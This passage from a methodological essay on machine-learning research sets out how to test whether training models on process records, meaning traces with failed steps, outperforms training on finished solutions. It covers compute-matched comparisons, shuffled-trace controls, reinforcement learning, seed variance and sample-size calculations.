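Models trained on process records often write longer answers, which gives them more chances to find a solution. When Qin and colleagues compared training on search traces with training on solution paths on Countdown, giving both models equal computation reversed which one did better. They also tested several limits, from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens for the search model, because a model that leads with little computation may fall behind with more. For research agents, the limit should cover experiments and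 GPU time as well as tokens.

Researchers can't fix an unequal limit afterwards by comparing answers of similar length. In the Greek experiments, the original model got 82.5% of questions right when its reasoning was under 400 words and 72.3% when it was longer. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute the difference to harder questions getting longer answers. Grouping answers by length would therefore compare the models on different questions.

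When a task has a reliable checker, researchers should report both the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds and the chance that all of them do. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one coding agent solved 34.4% of bugs on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. Training on process records might make an agent more consistent without letting it solve any new problems, and an average score can't distinguish between these two kinds of improvement.

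### Shuffled steps and irrelevant errors

Even if a model trained on the records does better in all these comparisons, the real sequence of events may not be the reason. The model could be benefiting from longer text or from the general style of an investigation. Training on two altered versions of the records can test this.

One version of the data for comparison shuffles the steps within each record, which keeps the facts and vocabulary but destroys the order. Each command should stay with its output, since a model would otherwise learn to put results before the commands that produce them. Shuffling can still produce nonsense, such as a test that passes before the code is repaired. A less disruptive version gives the finished program followed by a list of what failed and under which conditions. If training on this version works as well as training on the full record, the record's benefit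 probably comes from the facts about failure.

The other version keeps the correct steps and replaces the errors with errors from unrelated tasks. If a model learns just as much from these, a developer has no reason to pay for real failures. Ye and colleagues partly tested this with artificial errors. The best kind, steps taken from later in the same solution, worked nearly as well as real errors.

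Earlier experiments with altered records gave conflicting results. Li and colleagues found that shuffling hurt their maths models, while Valmeekam and colleagues found that reasoning from the wrong maze worked as well as the right reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) suggests that task difficulty explains part of the conflict. On grade-school maths problems, a model trained on swapped reasoning fell sharply behind one trained on correct reasoning as the number of operations grew. A test with only easy tasks could therefore make irrelevant errors look as good as real ones.

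The control should include a version in which every error is irrelevant. The maze experiments suggest that mixing real and irrelevant errors may do harm simply by making the training data inconsistent.

### Testing again after reinforcement learning

A comparison made before RL can give the wrong answer for a developer who plans to use RL. In Qin and colleagues' Countdown experiment, RL improved the search model at every limit but reduced the solution-only model's gains from extra attempts. Both models in a comparison should therefore get the same RL tasks, number of attempts and limit on answer length. The length limit must fit the process-trained model's longer answers, or RL will penalise that model when its answers are cut off.

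The models trained on altered records need RL too. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) reports that models trained on swapped traces gave more correct answers after further training, though their written reasoning remained almost entirely invalid. An improvement after RL therefore doesn't show that the original records taught sound reasoning.

A developer who doesn't buy process records can spend the money on more RL, so a comparison at equal cost should give the finished-work model that extra training.

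### How much scores change by chance

Kirouane and Petrocheilos learned late in their project how much chance affected their scores. None of their 15 fine-tuned models scored higher than the original model, so they spent several weeks blaming the training data and built five more datasets. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting adjustment and the order of the examples. The scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training method they had been trying to explain, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written.

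That model scored low partly because it failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. Wrong submission formats were also the most common failure of the agents trained in *ML-AutoResearch*, so comparisons of agents should report format errors separately from wrong answers.

Other projects have found less variation. *SD-Search* (2026) trained models to answer questions with a search engine, using five seeds. *MLToolBench* (2026), which covers agents for machine-learning development, repeated RL three times from one fine-tuned model. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared three nearly identical RL runs, and *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated RL for coding with three seeds. Their standard deviations, in percentage points, were:

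| Source | Stage repeated | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | SFT | 4.4 |
| *SD-Search*, three large tests | SFT or RL | 0.6–1.0 |
| *SD-Search*, a 125-question test | SFT or RL | 2.2–2.8 |
| *MLToolBench* | RL only | 1.0 |
| *OpenThoughts-Agent* | RL only | 0.8–1.0 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, 7B model | RL only | 0.7–1.0 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, 32B model | RL only | 0.5 or less |

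*SD-Search* found that results varied slightly less with SFT than with RL, but the largest variation in the table comes from SFT. There is no standard figure for this variation, so researchers have to measure it in their own setup. If they repeat only the RL stage, they miss any variation from the fine-tuning before it.

Scores vary even when nobody retrains the model. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their coding agents ten times on the same 500 bugs, and the best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't prevent this. In one case, two runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one searched a single file and failed to fix the bug, while the other searched a whole folder and fixed it.

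Scores on small tests are much noisier. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine reasoning models 20 times each on maths problems and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. On the 30-question AIME, one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Running the same model on different computers changed its AIME score by as much as 8 points.

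Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested recent small models made by training a DeepSeek model further, mostly with RL. On the 2024 AIME, these models' improved scores were within the range that the original model reached by chance. The researchers recommend averaging at least 10 runs on tests this small. Several of the experiments on errors and dead ends also used the AIME, so small differences in their results deserve the same caution.

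### How many models to train

Suppose researchers want to compare two training methods whose scores vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, and the true difference between the methods is Δ. The number of seeds needed for each method is about

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² σ² / Δ².

Here z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Since 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 15.7,

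n ≈ 15.7 σ² / Δ².

With a standard deviation of 2 points and a true difference of 3 points, the comparison needs 15.7 × 4 / 9 ≈ 7 seeds per method. This formula assumes that the standard deviation is known. Estimating it from the same few runs raises the number to 8.

In *ML-AutoResearch*, the standard deviation for the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.040, and training raised its score by 0.039. If a model trained on finished work scored 0.039 lower than this trained model, researchers would need 17 seeds per method to detect the difference reliably. If training on finished work delivered half the gain, they would need about 66, because halving the difference quadruples the number of seeds needed.

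Three trial runs aren't enough to plan such an experiment. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points from three runs, and calculated that this was compatible with a true value anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. Under the formula, detecting a difference of 3 points would take 10 seeds at the low end of that range and more than 1,300 at the high end. Two of their runs were nearly identical while the third collapsed, so the results may not follow a bell curve, which the formula requires. Publishing every seed's score would let readers see such collapses.

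Testing each trained model several times helps, but only up to a point. If σₜ is the standard deviation from training and σₑ the one from testing, the variance to put in the formula is

σₜ² + σₑ² / m,

where m is the number of test runs per model. With σₜ = 2, σₑ = 1.5 and a difference of 3 points, one test run per model calls for 11 seeds and five test runs call for 8. No amount of testing brings it below 7, because a thousand tests of one trained model show only how good that model is.

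### Controls in the main studies

The table below lists controls used in the experiments most relevant to process records. A dash means the experiment did not use that control.

| Experiment | Finished-work set | Held equal in training | Equal computation in test | Altered records | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, synthetic maths | Same problem generator | Tokens | – | Artificial errors | – |
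| Stream of Search, Countdown | Separate solutions | Problems, training steps | – | – | Search model only |
| Qin and colleagues, Countdown | Cut from the same traces | Solved problems | Yes | – | Both models |
| Alexis Ross and colleagues, student programs | Last version in each trace | Tokens | – | Artificial edits | – |
| Gandhi and colleagues, web pages | Pages without the four habits | Tokens | – | – | Both models |
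| Li and colleagues, maths | Solutions from the same traces | Problems | – | Shuffled and replaced steps | – |
| Valmeekam and colleagues, mazes | Paths through the same mazes | Problems | – | Swapped traces | Trace models only |
| *ML-AutoResearch* | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gong and colleagues, guides in the prompt | Papers from the same projects | Projects | – | Shuffled decisions | – |
| Gong and colleagues, trained model | – | – | – | – | Process model only |

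The best-controlled experiments used puzzles, mathematics or beginners' programs.

### A complete design

A full test on research tasks is feasible at a tenth of the budget in the first example. One teacher agent would solve 20,000 machine-learning tasks, and the researchers would save every step. They would then fine-tune copies of one base model on different sets made from those runs. If failed steps take up half of a typical record, the sets could be:

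| Training set | Examples | Tokens | What it means if full records do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full records | 1,000 | 30 million | – |
| Finished programs, same problems | 1,000 | 1.5 million | The steps add something to the solutions |
| Finished programs, same cost | 4,000 | 6 million | The records are worth their price |
| Finished programs, same tokens | 20,000 | 30 million | The records make better use of training |
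| Records without failed steps | 2,000 | 30 million | The failures themselves help |
| Shuffled records | 1,000 | 30 million | The order of events matters |
| Records with errors from other tasks | 1,000 | 30 million | The errors have to be relevant |

The third row uses the earlier invented prices, as though the developer were buying each set. All the finished programs would appear as short agent runs. With eight seeds for each set, the researchers would fine-tune 56 models. This is feasible because one pass through 30 million tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or a few hours on one modern GPU. RL takes far more compute, so the researchers could limit it to the full records, the finished programs at equal cost and at equal tokens, and the records with irrelevant errors.

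The test would use several hundred new tasks from projects that ended after the base model's training data was collected. Programs would score the results, and every model would have the same limit on computation. Half the tasks would use an unfamiliar interface. The tasks should also separate the possible benefits:

- To test recovery, the agent takes over a run just after a mistake.
- To test search, it gets a long task on which each check is expensive.
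- To test knowledge of failures, it faces pairs of tasks in which a known failure applies to only one, such as a short and a long training run with nanosets.

Researchers should write down their predictions before training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos predicted that choosing examples for their reasoning structure would beat random selection by more than 2 points. The two methods scored 69.5% and 69.0%, respectively. Because the prediction was written down, its failure was harder to explain away.

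The main prediction here would be that full records beat finished programs by at least 3 points after RL, both at equal tokens and at equal cost. With eight seeds and a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 2.1 points. A measured lead of less than 0.9 points in either comparison would therefore rule out the predicted benefit and count against process data. A lead of 1.5 points would be inconclusive, and more seeds would be needed.

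Process records could outperform finished work in some comparisons and still not be worth buying. If they came out ahead only when both datasets covered the same number of problems, a developer would do better to collect more finished work. If irrelevant errors helped as much as the errors in the records, a program could generate them. If the records helped only when an agent took over after a mistake, short examples of errors and corrections might provide the same benefit in much less text.
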